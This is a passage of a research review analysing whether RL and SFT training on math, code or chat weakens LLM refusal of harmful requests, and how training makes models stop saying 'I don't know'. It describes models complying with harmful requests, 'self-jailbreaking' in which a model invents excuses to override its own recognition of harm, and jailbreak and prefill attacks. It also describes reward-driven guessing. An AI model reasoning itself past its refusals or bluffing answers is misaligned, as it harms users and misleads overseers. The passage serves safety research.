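Cho and colleagues compared each of six RLVR-trained models with the model they took to be its starting point. They trained three of the six themselves and downloaded the others. Five were trained on math and one, CodeR1, on code. The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained base model; Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in math; and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For contrast, they also tested OpenThinker and s1.1-32B, which other developers had made from the 32-billion-parameter model by SFT on reasoning examples.

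The harmful requests came from five collections: I-BeaverTails (1,000 varied requests), I-CoNa (178 requests for hate speech), I-Controversial (40 requests on polarising topics such as immigration), I-PhysicalSafety (100 requests about physical danger) and Q-Harm (100 harmful questions). Every prompt ended with an instruction to think step by step, and there was no system message. The harm scores below come from the 0-to-4 classifier mentioned earlier, and the unsafe rates come from the HarmBench classifier.

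Averaged over the six models, the harm score fell by 0.019 and the unsafe rate by 3.2 points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). For the two SFT models, the harm score rose by 0.828 and the unsafe rate by 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues report p-values of 0.971 and 1.000 for the models trained with RLVR, which they take as evidence that safety is maintained. But they tested only for an increase in harm, so the high p-values mean that the average did not rise, not that each model stayed the same.

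### What the average hides

Cho and colleagues also published results for each model and prompt set. Weighting the sets by size gives the following figures, which reproduce all four pooled averages. The changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Starting model | Training | Unsafe rate before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Change in harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math, RLVR | 26.0 | 28.6 | +2.6 | −0.06 |
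| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math, RLVR (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math, RLVR (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 | −20.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math, RLVR | 14.5 | 16.9 | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, RLVR | 14.5 | 15.2 | +0.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Math, RLVR | 9.8 | 13.8 | +4.0 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker, SFT | 9.8 | 25.0 | +15.2 | +0.60 |
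| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B, SFT | 9.8 | 44.1 | +34.3 | +1.05 |

The fall in the average unsafe rate comes entirely from the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Across the other models, the rate rises by an average of 2.4 points. This is about three times the standard error, which is about 0.8 points if all responses are treated as independent.

Those two models are best considered separately. Their starting model gave harmful help with 60% of the requests, so it had little refusal to lose. Training also probably didn't teach it to refuse. The REINFORCE++ run, which used a different algorithm with the same reward, cut the unsafe rate by 20 points, but the harm score fell by only 0.09 on a four-point scale. HarmBench doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the unsafe rate can fall because the answers get worse. The REINFORCE++ model scored 57.8% on MATH500, compared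 with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that the run damaged its general ability.

The average change in the harm score is also near zero because increases and decreases cancel out. The score fell by 0.21 for the code model and rose by 0.19 for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on math.

The narrow interval around the pooled rate is also misleading. It is based on thousands of responses, but they come from only six models, each trained once. Treating each model as one observation widens the interval to about −13 to +7 points. Another model trained the same way could therefore get considerably better or considerably worse.

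### Math compared with code

Three of the six models are the most relevant to this question because Cho and colleagues compare them with instruction-tuned models that had already learned to refuse. I-BeaverTails, the largest prompt set, gives the most precise estimates. The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.1 percentage points for a rate of 14.3% on 1,000 prompts. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 1.6 points. Pairing the responses by prompt would probably reduce it, but Cho and colleagues' tables don't include individual responses.

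Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 14.3%. The math model built on it had a rate of 17.1%, a rise of 2.8 points (95% interval about −0.4 to 6.0). The code model had a rate of 14.9%, a rise of 0.6 points (−2.5 to 3.7). Neither rise is clearly different from zero, and neither is the 2.2-point gap between the math and code models. But the intervals don't rule out a moderate effect, and a 6-point rise from a base of 14% would matter to a developer.

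The evidence is stronger for the larger model, whose rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after math training, an increase of nearly four standard errors. Its harm score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. But the increase was specific to I-BeaverTails. On the other four prompt sets combined, the rate was 9.6% before training and 9.3% after, so the result may depend on the kind of request. Cho and colleagues describe the effect of model size as slight, based on harm scores averaged over the prompt sets.

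On I-BeaverTails, the math model had a harm score of 1.55 and the code model 1.20, a gap of more than six standard errors. This would be good evidence that math training does more damage than code training if both had started from the same model, but they did not.

Cho and colleagues compare CodeR1 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *Code-R1* that they trained it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a separate long-context version that Cho and colleagues' results don't include. If that version's unsafe rate on I-BeaverTails was 12%, for example, code training raised the rate by about 3 points, as much as math training did, but if it was 17%, code training lowered it. The math and code models also came from different teams, and Liu and Zhang used 12,000 code problems, 832 updates and their own training script. The difference between the math and code results therefore can't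 be attributed to the domain. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs allow a comparison from the same starting point because they all began from one base model.

Even the math training set is uncertain. Cho and colleagues name GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in their main text and capability results, but their table of training settings lists MATH, which consists of competition problems. The difference affects how much the models could have learned. The 32-billion-parameter model already solved 95.5% of the GSM8K test problems. If the training problems were equally easy and the model generated a group of eight answers to each, as in the recipe from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, at most about 31% of the groups would have provided a learning signal.

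The capability results also suggest that training changed little. The 7-billion-parameter math model fell from 91.4% to 90.4% on GSM8K and from 77.2% to 76.2% on MATH500, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.1 and 0.6 points, respectively. Both improved on AIME 2024, but by only one or two of its 30 problems. A run that barely improves math is a weak test of whether math training harms refusal, which makes the rise in the larger model's unsafe rate more notable.

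### Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces

The SFT models changed far more. On I-BeaverTails, the unsafe rate rose from 9.9% to 27.5% for OpenThinker and to 50.3% for s1.1-32B. Both started from the same model as the 32-billion-parameter math run, so the starting model doesn't explain the difference. Cho and colleagues infer that using a verifiable reward protects refusal.

But the runs also differ in how much the models learned. On AIME 2024, the SFT models rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the math run reached 16.7%. Perhaps any method that improved the model's math this much would have weakened refusal by a similar amount. The training examples also differed, and those for s1.1 covered science and puzzles as well as math.

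In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated one cause with a better-controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 20,000 math questions with worked solutions. For one copy, each example also included a stronger model's long reasoning, with its false starts and corrections, before the solution. They tested both models on harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if a judge gave it the highest harm rating.

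The starting model gave such a response to 20.0% of the requests. The rate was 23.3% after training without the long reasoning and 53.7% after training with it. Math questions and correct solutions alone therefore had little effect, and most of the increase came from imitating the long reasoning. The same pattern appeared in two other base models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the long examples teach a general habit of persistence, in which the model keeps trying alternatives until it gets past an obstacle. When the request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse. If so, the lines of reasoning that succeed at math would be less safe elsewhere, making the covariance in Cho and colleagues' formula negative. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the same habit without any examples to imitate. Ren and colleagues also trained models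 with GRPO on the same math questions but did not report how those models respond to harmful requests, so their results can't be used to compare how the two training methods affect refusal.

Other SFT studies also found that reasoning data can weaken refusal, although not in every model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that even small-scale fine-tuning on GSM8K with written reasoning made models more responsive to malicious requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised the success rate of an attack on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 7.9% to 58.6%. The same kind of training made Qwen3-8B and the base version of Qwen2.5-32B more resistant. Because the effect depends so much on the starting model, it cannot be attributed to the math or reasoning data alone.

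### Self-jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse, for instance by claiming that a dangerous question is for a novel. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models often invent such excuses themselves. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, a model may note that this is illegal but go on to help, assuming that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences even though the user never said so.

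Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark. They report that the reasoning models gave unsafe responses to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with less than 5% for the corresponding ordinary models. They used a low threshold, counting a response as unsafe if it scored above 1 on a five-point scale, where a score of 2 requires only one useful detail or some vague guidance. Between 20% and 60% of the unsafe responses followed reasoning that contained a self-jailbreak, which means that much of the harmful compliance happened without one.

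Yong and Bach describe two of the nine models as trained only by reinforcement learning, but neither shows that such training removes refusal from a model that had it. The training histories are as follows:

| Models | Training |
|---|---|
| s1.1 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), R1-distilled Qwen 7B, R1-distilled Llama 8B | SFT |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | Reinforcement learning on a model already trained by SFT on reasoning |
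| UniReason 14B | Reinforcement learning on a pretrained base model |
| rStar-Coder 0.6B | Unknown |

Nemotron's earlier SFT may have weakened its refusals, because Yong and Bach compare the final model with the one that preceded both training stages. They also found self-jailbreaking in UniReason, a math model that Huan and colleagues trained with GRPO. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.0% to 55.7%, so it learned far more math than the models of Cho and colleagues. But it started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not gone through the usual safety training. Yong and Bach list its base model only as "Qwen3". A harmful-response rate below 5% would be surprising for the pretrained version, because Ren and colleagues found that it gave maximally harmful responses to 20.0% of their test requests. The baseline was probably the chat model, in which case the difference includes the effect of safety training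 that UniReason never had.

These results also cannot separate the effects of math training from those of code training, because the only model trained mainly on code, rStar-Coder, is the smallest of the nine and its training method is unknown.

Yong and Bach's internal measurements help explain the SFT cases. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of opposite instructions, such as always to help and always to decline, and took the average difference between the resulting activations as a "compliance" direction. They found a "perceived harmfulness" direction in a similar way, using instructions that made the model label requests as safe or unsafe. They then measured compliance and perceived harmfulness by how far a model's activations point along each direction.

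On harmful requests, s1.1-7B had strongly positive compliance scores at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, while the model it was fine-tuned from had strongly negative scores. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model more inclined to comply even before it wrote a justification for doing so.

The excuses themselves shifted the model's activations toward compliance. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach measured the activations before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence, then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. On average, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten ones lowered the compliance score by 0.2 and raised perceived harmfulness by 0.1. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction after an excuse, the model refused more often.

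When asked directly, the models still classified 95–99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe, so they had not forgotten what is harmful. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a model first recognises harmful intent and then overrides that judgement as it reasons. This is a reason not to rely on tests of safety knowledge after math or code training, because a model can pass them and still comply with harmful requests.

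Excuses alone don't determine whether a model complies with harmful requests, however. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, a keyword detector found excuses in 6.3% of the starting model's responses, 31.0% after training without long reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. Training without long reasoning raised harmful compliance by only 3.3 points, even though excuses became almost five times as common.

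### What 50 safety examples restored

Yong and Bach largely prevented the loss of refusal in the models they retrained by adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 science and puzzle examples in s1.1. When they trained the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this mix, its unsafe rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% after training on s1.1 alone, with no loss on the math and science tests. For a Llama model, the rates were 8.1% and 81.7%.

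The safety examples protected the model less well against deliberate attacks. The retrained Qwen model was unsafe 14.6% of the time when Yong and Bach wrote the start of its response to lead it towards compliance, and 19.7% of the time on a large collection of jailbreak prompts. Without the safety examples, both rates were above 90%.

Self-jailbreaking persisted after retraining. About 37% of the model's safe responses contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score had fallen, which again suggests that the general inclination to help matters more than the excuses.

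If so few examples can have such a large effect, a small amount of safety data in one training mix could easily outweigh the difference between math and code. Yong and Bach tested the repair only with SFT, where the model copies a written refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model would have to produce a refusal before the reward could make refusing more likely, and a model that has almost stopped refusing would rarely do so.

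## What do five training mixes from one base model show?

Ettinger and colleagues trained all five Olmo 3 RL-Zero models from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, whereas the models in Cho and colleagues' comparison had different starting points. Latif and colleagues later tested the five on harmful requests. On one set of requests, unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general chat, while math training made no clear difference. However, the runs differ in more than their domain, and the high rate for general chat depends on which judge is used.

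### Five recipes

These runs skip fine-tuning, but the base model had already been trained on assistant-style answers because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data and reasoning examples late in pretraining.

| Run | Training prompts | Reward | Updates | Prompt template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | About 13,300 problems from four collections | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 | 2,000 | "Solve step by step", with the answer on the last line |
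| Code | Sample of the code problems used for the Olmo 3 reasoning model | Program tests | 3,000 (first release) | Own short prompt, similar to the math one |
| Instruction following | Sample of the same model's prompts, with up to five constraints each | 1 if every constraint is met, otherwise 0 | – | Own short prompt |
| General chat | Sample of the same model's chat prompts | AI judge's score, from 0 to 1 | – | Own short prompt |
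| Mix | All four domains | The reward for each domain | – | – |

A dash means Ettinger and colleagues give no separate figure or description. They list one group of settings for RL-Zero: 2,000 updates, each on 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt, and a dataset of 13,314 prompts. The math set is that size, so the settings may describe only the math run, which would have gone through its problems almost five times. The weights of the first code model, *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), came from step 3,000, so that model may have had 50% more updates than the math model.

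The prompts also differ in difficulty. For math, Ettinger and colleagues removed the problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts. The non-math prompts came from a collection they had filtered for a stronger model, removing those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. A problem that suits the stronger model could be very hard for the base model. Active sampling partly compensates by drawing prompts until the batch is full of ones on which the model's answers received different scores.

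The reward may matter most for safety. In math, code and instruction following, a program decides the score. In general chat, another language model, Qwen3 32B, rates each answer, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Its instructions cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, detail and how well the answer follows the user's wishes, but not harm. Training therefore rewards the model for giving people what they ask for. The effect of chat prompts can't be separated from the effect of this judge.

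Latif and colleagues also did not record the exact versions of the models they tested. Ettinger and colleagues released the math and code models twice. In the first release, they limited answers to 12,000 tokens and left unfinished answers out of the updates. In the second, called Olmo 3.1, they raised the limit to 16,000 and included unfinished answers. The other three models exist only in the first release, so the math and code models that Latif and colleagues tested may differ from them in these settings too.

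### The random-reward control

Ettinger and colleagues also trained the base model with random rewards of 0 or 1 to check whether test questions had leaked into the pretraining data. If the model has memorised such questions, training with a meaningless reward can bring out the stored answers and raise its scores. The scores stayed flat or fell, which suggests that the gains in the real math run came from the reward. In the VeriLogic experiment on Qwen3-8B, however, random rewards produced most of the gain.

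This control could also help answer the safety question. If each reward is a coin toss, about 99% of groups of eight answers contain both zeros and ones, so the model keeps receiving updates that carry no information about the task. A rise in its unsafe rate would show that refusal can weaken simply because the weights keep changing. But Latif and colleagues did not test a random-reward model, and none is among the released RL-Zero models that Ettinger and colleagues list. If the unsafe rate did not rise, that would not rule out this explanation, since random updates partly cancel out and may change the model less than real training does.

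### Unsafe rates after each run

Latif and colleagues sent each model the 1,200 public AILuminate requests and 436 requests from SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, but a loading error removed four. Each model gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses. Latif and colleagues also report results from SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small model trained to decide whether a response fulfils the request.

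The table adds rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published rates with Wilson's formula, which Latif and colleagues use elsewhere in their audit. For a rate p on n requests, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

| Model | SORRY-Bench, Haiku (%) | AILuminate, Haiku (%) | SORRY-Bench, own judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 (34.5–43.6) | 35.4 (32.8–38.2) | 55.4 |
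| General chat | 55.7 (51.0–60.3) | 59.3 (56.5–62.0) | 89.0 |
| Math | 35.1 (30.8–39.7) | 39.2 (36.4–42.0) | 44.1 |
| Code | 25.7 (21.8–30.0) | 32.8 (30.2–35.5) | 47.3 |
| Mix | 20.2 (16.7–24.2) | 25.8 (23.4–28.4) | 37.2 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 (7.8–13.5) | 13.9 (12.1–16.0) | 18.1 |

With Haiku as the judge, three models clearly differ from the base model on both sets of requests, each time by at least five standard errors. The general chat model is 17 and 24 points higher, the instruction-following model is 29 and 22 points lower, and the model trained on the mix is 19 and 10 points lower.

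The math model's rate does not clearly differ from the base model's. It is 3.9 points lower on SORRY-Bench (95% interval for the difference −10.3 to +2.5), 3.8 points higher on AILuminate (−0.1 to +7.6), and about 1.7 points higher over all 1,636 requests (−1.6 to +5.0). The AILuminate result alone would be weak evidence that math training weakens refusal, but the SORRY-Bench difference is in the opposite direction. The code model's rate is 13 points below the base model's on SORRY-Bench but only 2.6 points below it on AILuminate, where the difference could be chance.

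Comparing math with code directly is more informative because both models went through reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The math model's unsafe rate is higher by 9.4 points on SORRY-Bench (3.3 to 15.5) and by 6.4 on AILuminate (2.6 to 10.2). Cho and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models came out in the same order. But under SORRY-Bench's own judge, the math model's rate is 3.2 points lower, which is well within the noise, so the evidence that math is worse than code depends on one judge.

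The intervals also don't account for differences between training runs, since each domain has only one model. Test results varied too when Latif and colleagues tested another Olmo 3 model twice with the same settings. Its unsafe rate was 3.0% and then 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. Such small shifts can't explain the large gaps for general chat or instruction following, but training runs with different seeds could vary by more.

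### Does general chat training really make the model less safe?

The results from the chat run fit the idea that a judge of helpfulness teaches a model to comply. SORRY-Bench's own judge found that the model fulfilled 89% of the harmful requests, compared with 55.4% for the base model. A further comparison by Latif and colleagues makes this less certain. Using a different judging procedure, they had three AI judges label responses from three of the models:

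| Model | Haiku (%) | GPT (%) | Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 33 | 28 |
| General chat | 67 | 31 | 21 |
| Math | 46 | 41 | 20 |

Only Haiku rated the chat model less safe than the base model. The math model had the highest unsafe rate when GPT was the judge, and the base model had the highest when Opus was. Opus sometimes declined to label responses about sensitive subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Latif and colleagues excluded those responses, so the unsafe rates based on Opus's labels may miss some of the worst cases.

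They also examined 246 responses on which the judges disagreed. In 134 of them, only Haiku chose "unsafe", often for borderline explanations, long discussions of harmful subjects or ambiguous short answers. Training on general chat could well produce more long discussions. The chat model may therefore engage with harmful requests more often but give little additional dangerous help. Human labels on a sample of its responses would help settle this.

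The low rate for instruction following depends less on which judge is used. Haiku and SORRY-Bench's judge both gave that model a far lower rate than the others. Latif and colleagues also used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies harmful content, to grade the AILuminate responses on a scale from "Excellent" to "Poor". The instruction-following model received "Good", while the base model and the other four RL-Zero models received "Poor".

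### Did any of the models learn to refuse?

The base model gave harmful help with 39% of the SORRY-Bench requests, which left plenty of room for the rate to rise. But the other 61% may not all have been refusals, since a base model may continue the request or change the subject. If training makes the model better at answering questions, its unsafe rate can rise even if it refuses just as often.

The opposite may have happened in the instruction-following run. The program there checks constraints such as format and length, but not whether the response is useful. A model could learn to write text that satisfies the constraints but contains little of what the user wanted, and its responses to harmful requests would then look safe. No reward in this run was designed to encourage refusals, so this explanation is at least as plausible as the model having learned to refuse. A test on harmless requests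 would distinguish the two, because a model that had become vague would do badly there too, but the audit does not include one for the RL-Zero models.

Latif and colleagues recorded an answer to every request from every Olmo 3 model, but they counted empty responses as recorded and safe, so missing answers can't be ruled out. They also stopped the RL-Zero models after 4,096 tokens, although training had allowed three or four times as many. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, to test 19 checkpoints from the Olmo 3.1 code run. Responses averaged about 4,200 tokens at step 1,500 and 5,300 at step 1,950. Harmful requests probably need less reasoning than programming problems, but if the code model wrote at similar length in the audit, the limit would have cut off many responses before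 they reached any harmful detail. The same could be true of the math model and the mix.

The prompt format is another possible cause. Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request as plain text to continue but used chat templates for the trained models, so every comparison with the base model includes a change of format. If the templates contain the short prompts from training, the math model may have received a harmful request wrapped in an instruction to solve a math problem. That would also affect comparisons between the trained models.

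The mixed run is hard to explain as a simple blend of the four domains. Its rates are about 11 points below the average of the four single-domain rates, which is 31.7% on SORRY-Bench and 36.3% on AILuminate. Instruction-following training may have a strong effect even in a mixture. But Ettinger and colleagues found that the mixed model improved less in each domain than the corresponding single-domain model, so it may also have had too little chat training to acquire the chat model's habits. Without runs that leave out one domain at a time, the low rates can't be attributed to any one domain.

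### Reruns that would isolate the domain

Latif and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the released models they compare have different training data and objectives. Researchers could resolve some of the doubts without training new models. They could retest the existing ones with one neutral prompt format and a limit of 16,000 tokens, then label each response as a refusal, a failure to answer or harmful help. Where intermediate checkpoints are available, they could also compare models after equal numbers of updates.

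Attributing the differences to a domain would require new runs. All five mixes and the random-reward control should use the same code, length limit, number of updates and treatment of unfinished answers, with prompts that the base model solves at similar rates. Three seeds for each would make 18 runs. Ettinger and colleagues used 72 GPUs for an RL-Zero run, so this would be expensive but possible for a well-funded group. Removing each domain from the mix in turn would add four recipes.

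To separate the effect of the chat prompts from that of their reward, researchers could repeat the general chat run, changing only the judge's instructions so that it gives low scores to harmful help. They could also repeat the math run with the original judge scoring the answers instead of the program. If the unsafe rate rose there too, the judge would explain the increase better than the subject of the prompts.

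The most useful change would be to start from a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Olmo 3 Instruct after SFT, for example, gave harmful help on only 3.0% of SORRY-Bench requests and 4.8% of AILuminate requests. With a starting rate that low, the same 1,636 requests would probably be enough to detect a rise of two or three percentage points, and reading a sample of the responses would show whether the model had stopped refusing.

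## Does math training make models answer questions that have no answer?

Math training makes models answer questions that have no answer when every problem in the training set has one. Shi and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning on competition math, after which the models almost never said "I don't know" to an impossible question. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, three of the four models learned to abstain on most such questions, including questions outside math. Shi and colleagues did not run a matching experiment with code, so it is unclear whether math itself contributes to the effect.

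### Four models and 40,007 solvable problems

Two of the models were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition math. Each run used PPO with a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) for 200 updates of 1,024 problems each, or about five passes through the data.

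To get unanswerable problems, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable ones in one of five ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | Donations double with each kilometre of a race, but the length of the race is missing |
| Make a condition vague | Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20 |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes |
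| Ask about something absent | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share some marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has |
| Delete the question | The problem describes two sisters' ages and ends with "How?" |

The model could choose which method to use, or decline if none of them suited the problem. Two of the researchers checked 300 rewritten problems and judged 87% of them unanswerable. They agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), since it can be hard to show that an olympiad problem has no solution.

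Shi and colleagues tested abstention on 246 rewritten problems that people had verified, 600 unanswerable word problems from the UMWP dataset, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. Before training, the models abstained on between 0 and 20% of questions, averaged over the three sets. After training, the rates on individual sets ranged from 0 to 16%, and 11 of the 12 were below 10%. The researchers call this drop in abstention the hallucination tax.

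The size of the drop in abstention is less certain than its direction. The paper's text gives an exact rate from before training in only one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, where abstention fell from 0.30 to 0.08. That is a relative fall of 73%, somewhat less than the "more than 80%" in the paper's summary. Models that almost never abstained before training had little room to fall.

### Why guessing pays

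In the ordinary math run, a reply of "I don't know" always earned zero, although the prompt invited it. A guess earned 1 if it was correct and zero if it was wrong, so guessing earned more on average whenever the model had any chance of solving the problem.

Adding unanswerable problems changes the calculation, because "I don't know" now earns 1 on those problems. Let u be the chance, judging from what the model has read and worked out, that a question is unanswerable, and let p be its chance of solving the question if it is answerable. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. Abstaining is better when

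u > (1 − u)p, or equivalently u > p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375, so a model that would usually solve such a problem should abstain once it thinks there is a 37.5% chance that the problem has no answer. With p = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.09.

The same formula explains why unanswerable problems can reduce accuracy. If a model cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart, u is the share of unanswerable problems in the training set, and the model should abstain whenever p is below u / (1 − u). At a share of 10%, it should abstain on problems it has less than an 11% chance of solving, which loses little accuracy. At 30% the cutoff rises to 43%, and at 50% it reaches 100%, so the model would do best to abstain on everything it is not certain to solve. Real models can tell the problems apart to some extent, but the worse they are at it, the more often abstaining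 on a solvable problem is the better choice.

This argument covers only prompts in the training set. The ordinary math run contained no unanswerable questions, so its reward did not directly favour one response to them over another. The models must have carried over a general habit of producing an answer, much as a habit of persistence might carry over from math to harmful requests. Only experiments can show how far the habit spreads.

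### Replacing one problem in ten

Shi and colleagues repeated each run with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions and all other settings unchanged. The table gives the abstention rate after the ordinary run, then after the run with unanswerable problems.

| Model | UMWP (math) | SelfAware (factual) | Rewritten competition math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
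| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

Average accuracy on five tests of answerable math fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points. The largest losses were on AMC23, a competition with only 40 problems, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 55% to 47%.

The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but its average abstention rate reached about 0.9 at 30%. A share of 1% had little effect on any model. One likely reason is that a model has to abstain sometimes before it can be rewarded for abstaining, as with refusals. At 1%, an update contains about ten unanswerable problems, so a model that abstains on one in a hundred of them would earn that reward about once in ten updates.

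Training on a high share of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on answerable ones, which is the direction the threshold predicts. When half the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable math fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The SelfAware results can't show that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, which is how Shi and colleagues interpret them. The paper reports results only for SelfAware's unanswerable questions, not for its 2,337 answerable ones. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to any question that didn't look like solvable math would also score close to 1. The small losses on answerable math show that the models don't abstain indiscriminately on math, but they could still do so on factual questions.

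### Changing the reward instead

Developers could also keep the same problems and penalize wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so abstaining is better when λ exceeds p / (1 − p), a condition known as Chow's rule.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. At that accuracy, declining to answer scores better on average than answering if the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is above 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty of roughly 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems in both runs. With a penalty of roughly 3, it kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the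 model improving during training until its accuracy passed 75%, the level above which answering scores better at a penalty of 3. They ran that setting only once.

Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so a model that abstains on nearly all of them is useless. Ideally, the penalty would teach a model to abstain only on problems it is likely to get wrong, but in these runs it mostly pushed the model towards giving the same response to every problem.

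*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixed the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so abstaining pays better when its reward is above that break-even value. Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct was right on 46.8% of a set of multiple-choice medical questions, so its break-even reward was about −0.06. After training, it abstained on 7% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, and all of them when it was 0.3. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct was right on 67.5%, so its break-even reward was 0.35, and it abstained on only 41% when the reward was 0.3. The test sets had around 100 questions, so these rates are rough, but they follow the incentive closely.

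On open-ended math, the Granite model's abstention rate stayed at zero after training. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which abstained on only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention for the reward to reinforce. The model also had little incentive to abstain, since abstaining earned −0.25 in that run, while answering earned about −0.08 on average at the start and more as the model improved. Teaching the model to abstain through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised abstention to 39%, but the share of correct answers was 35%, compared with 46% for the starting model.

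### Is math the cause, or the lack of unanswerable problems?

Shi and colleagues compared two sets of training runs, both almost entirely on math, with the same checker, number of updates and starting models. The only difference was whether some of the problems lacked an answer. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of impossible factual questions after training that included such problems, but on 1% after training that didn't. Training on math is therefore not enough by itself to make a model stop abstaining.

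Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, found the same contrast with a different model and algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first with SFT on 4,600 examples of answering and abstaining in several domains, then with GRPO on Shi and colleagues' math problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Their test has about 2,900 questions in eight domains. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they also report how often each model said "I don't know" to an answerable question.

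| Training | Abstains when unanswerable (%) | Abstains when answerable (%) | Accuracy when answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| SFT only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 12.5 | 53.3 |
| Both | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| Both, without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 |

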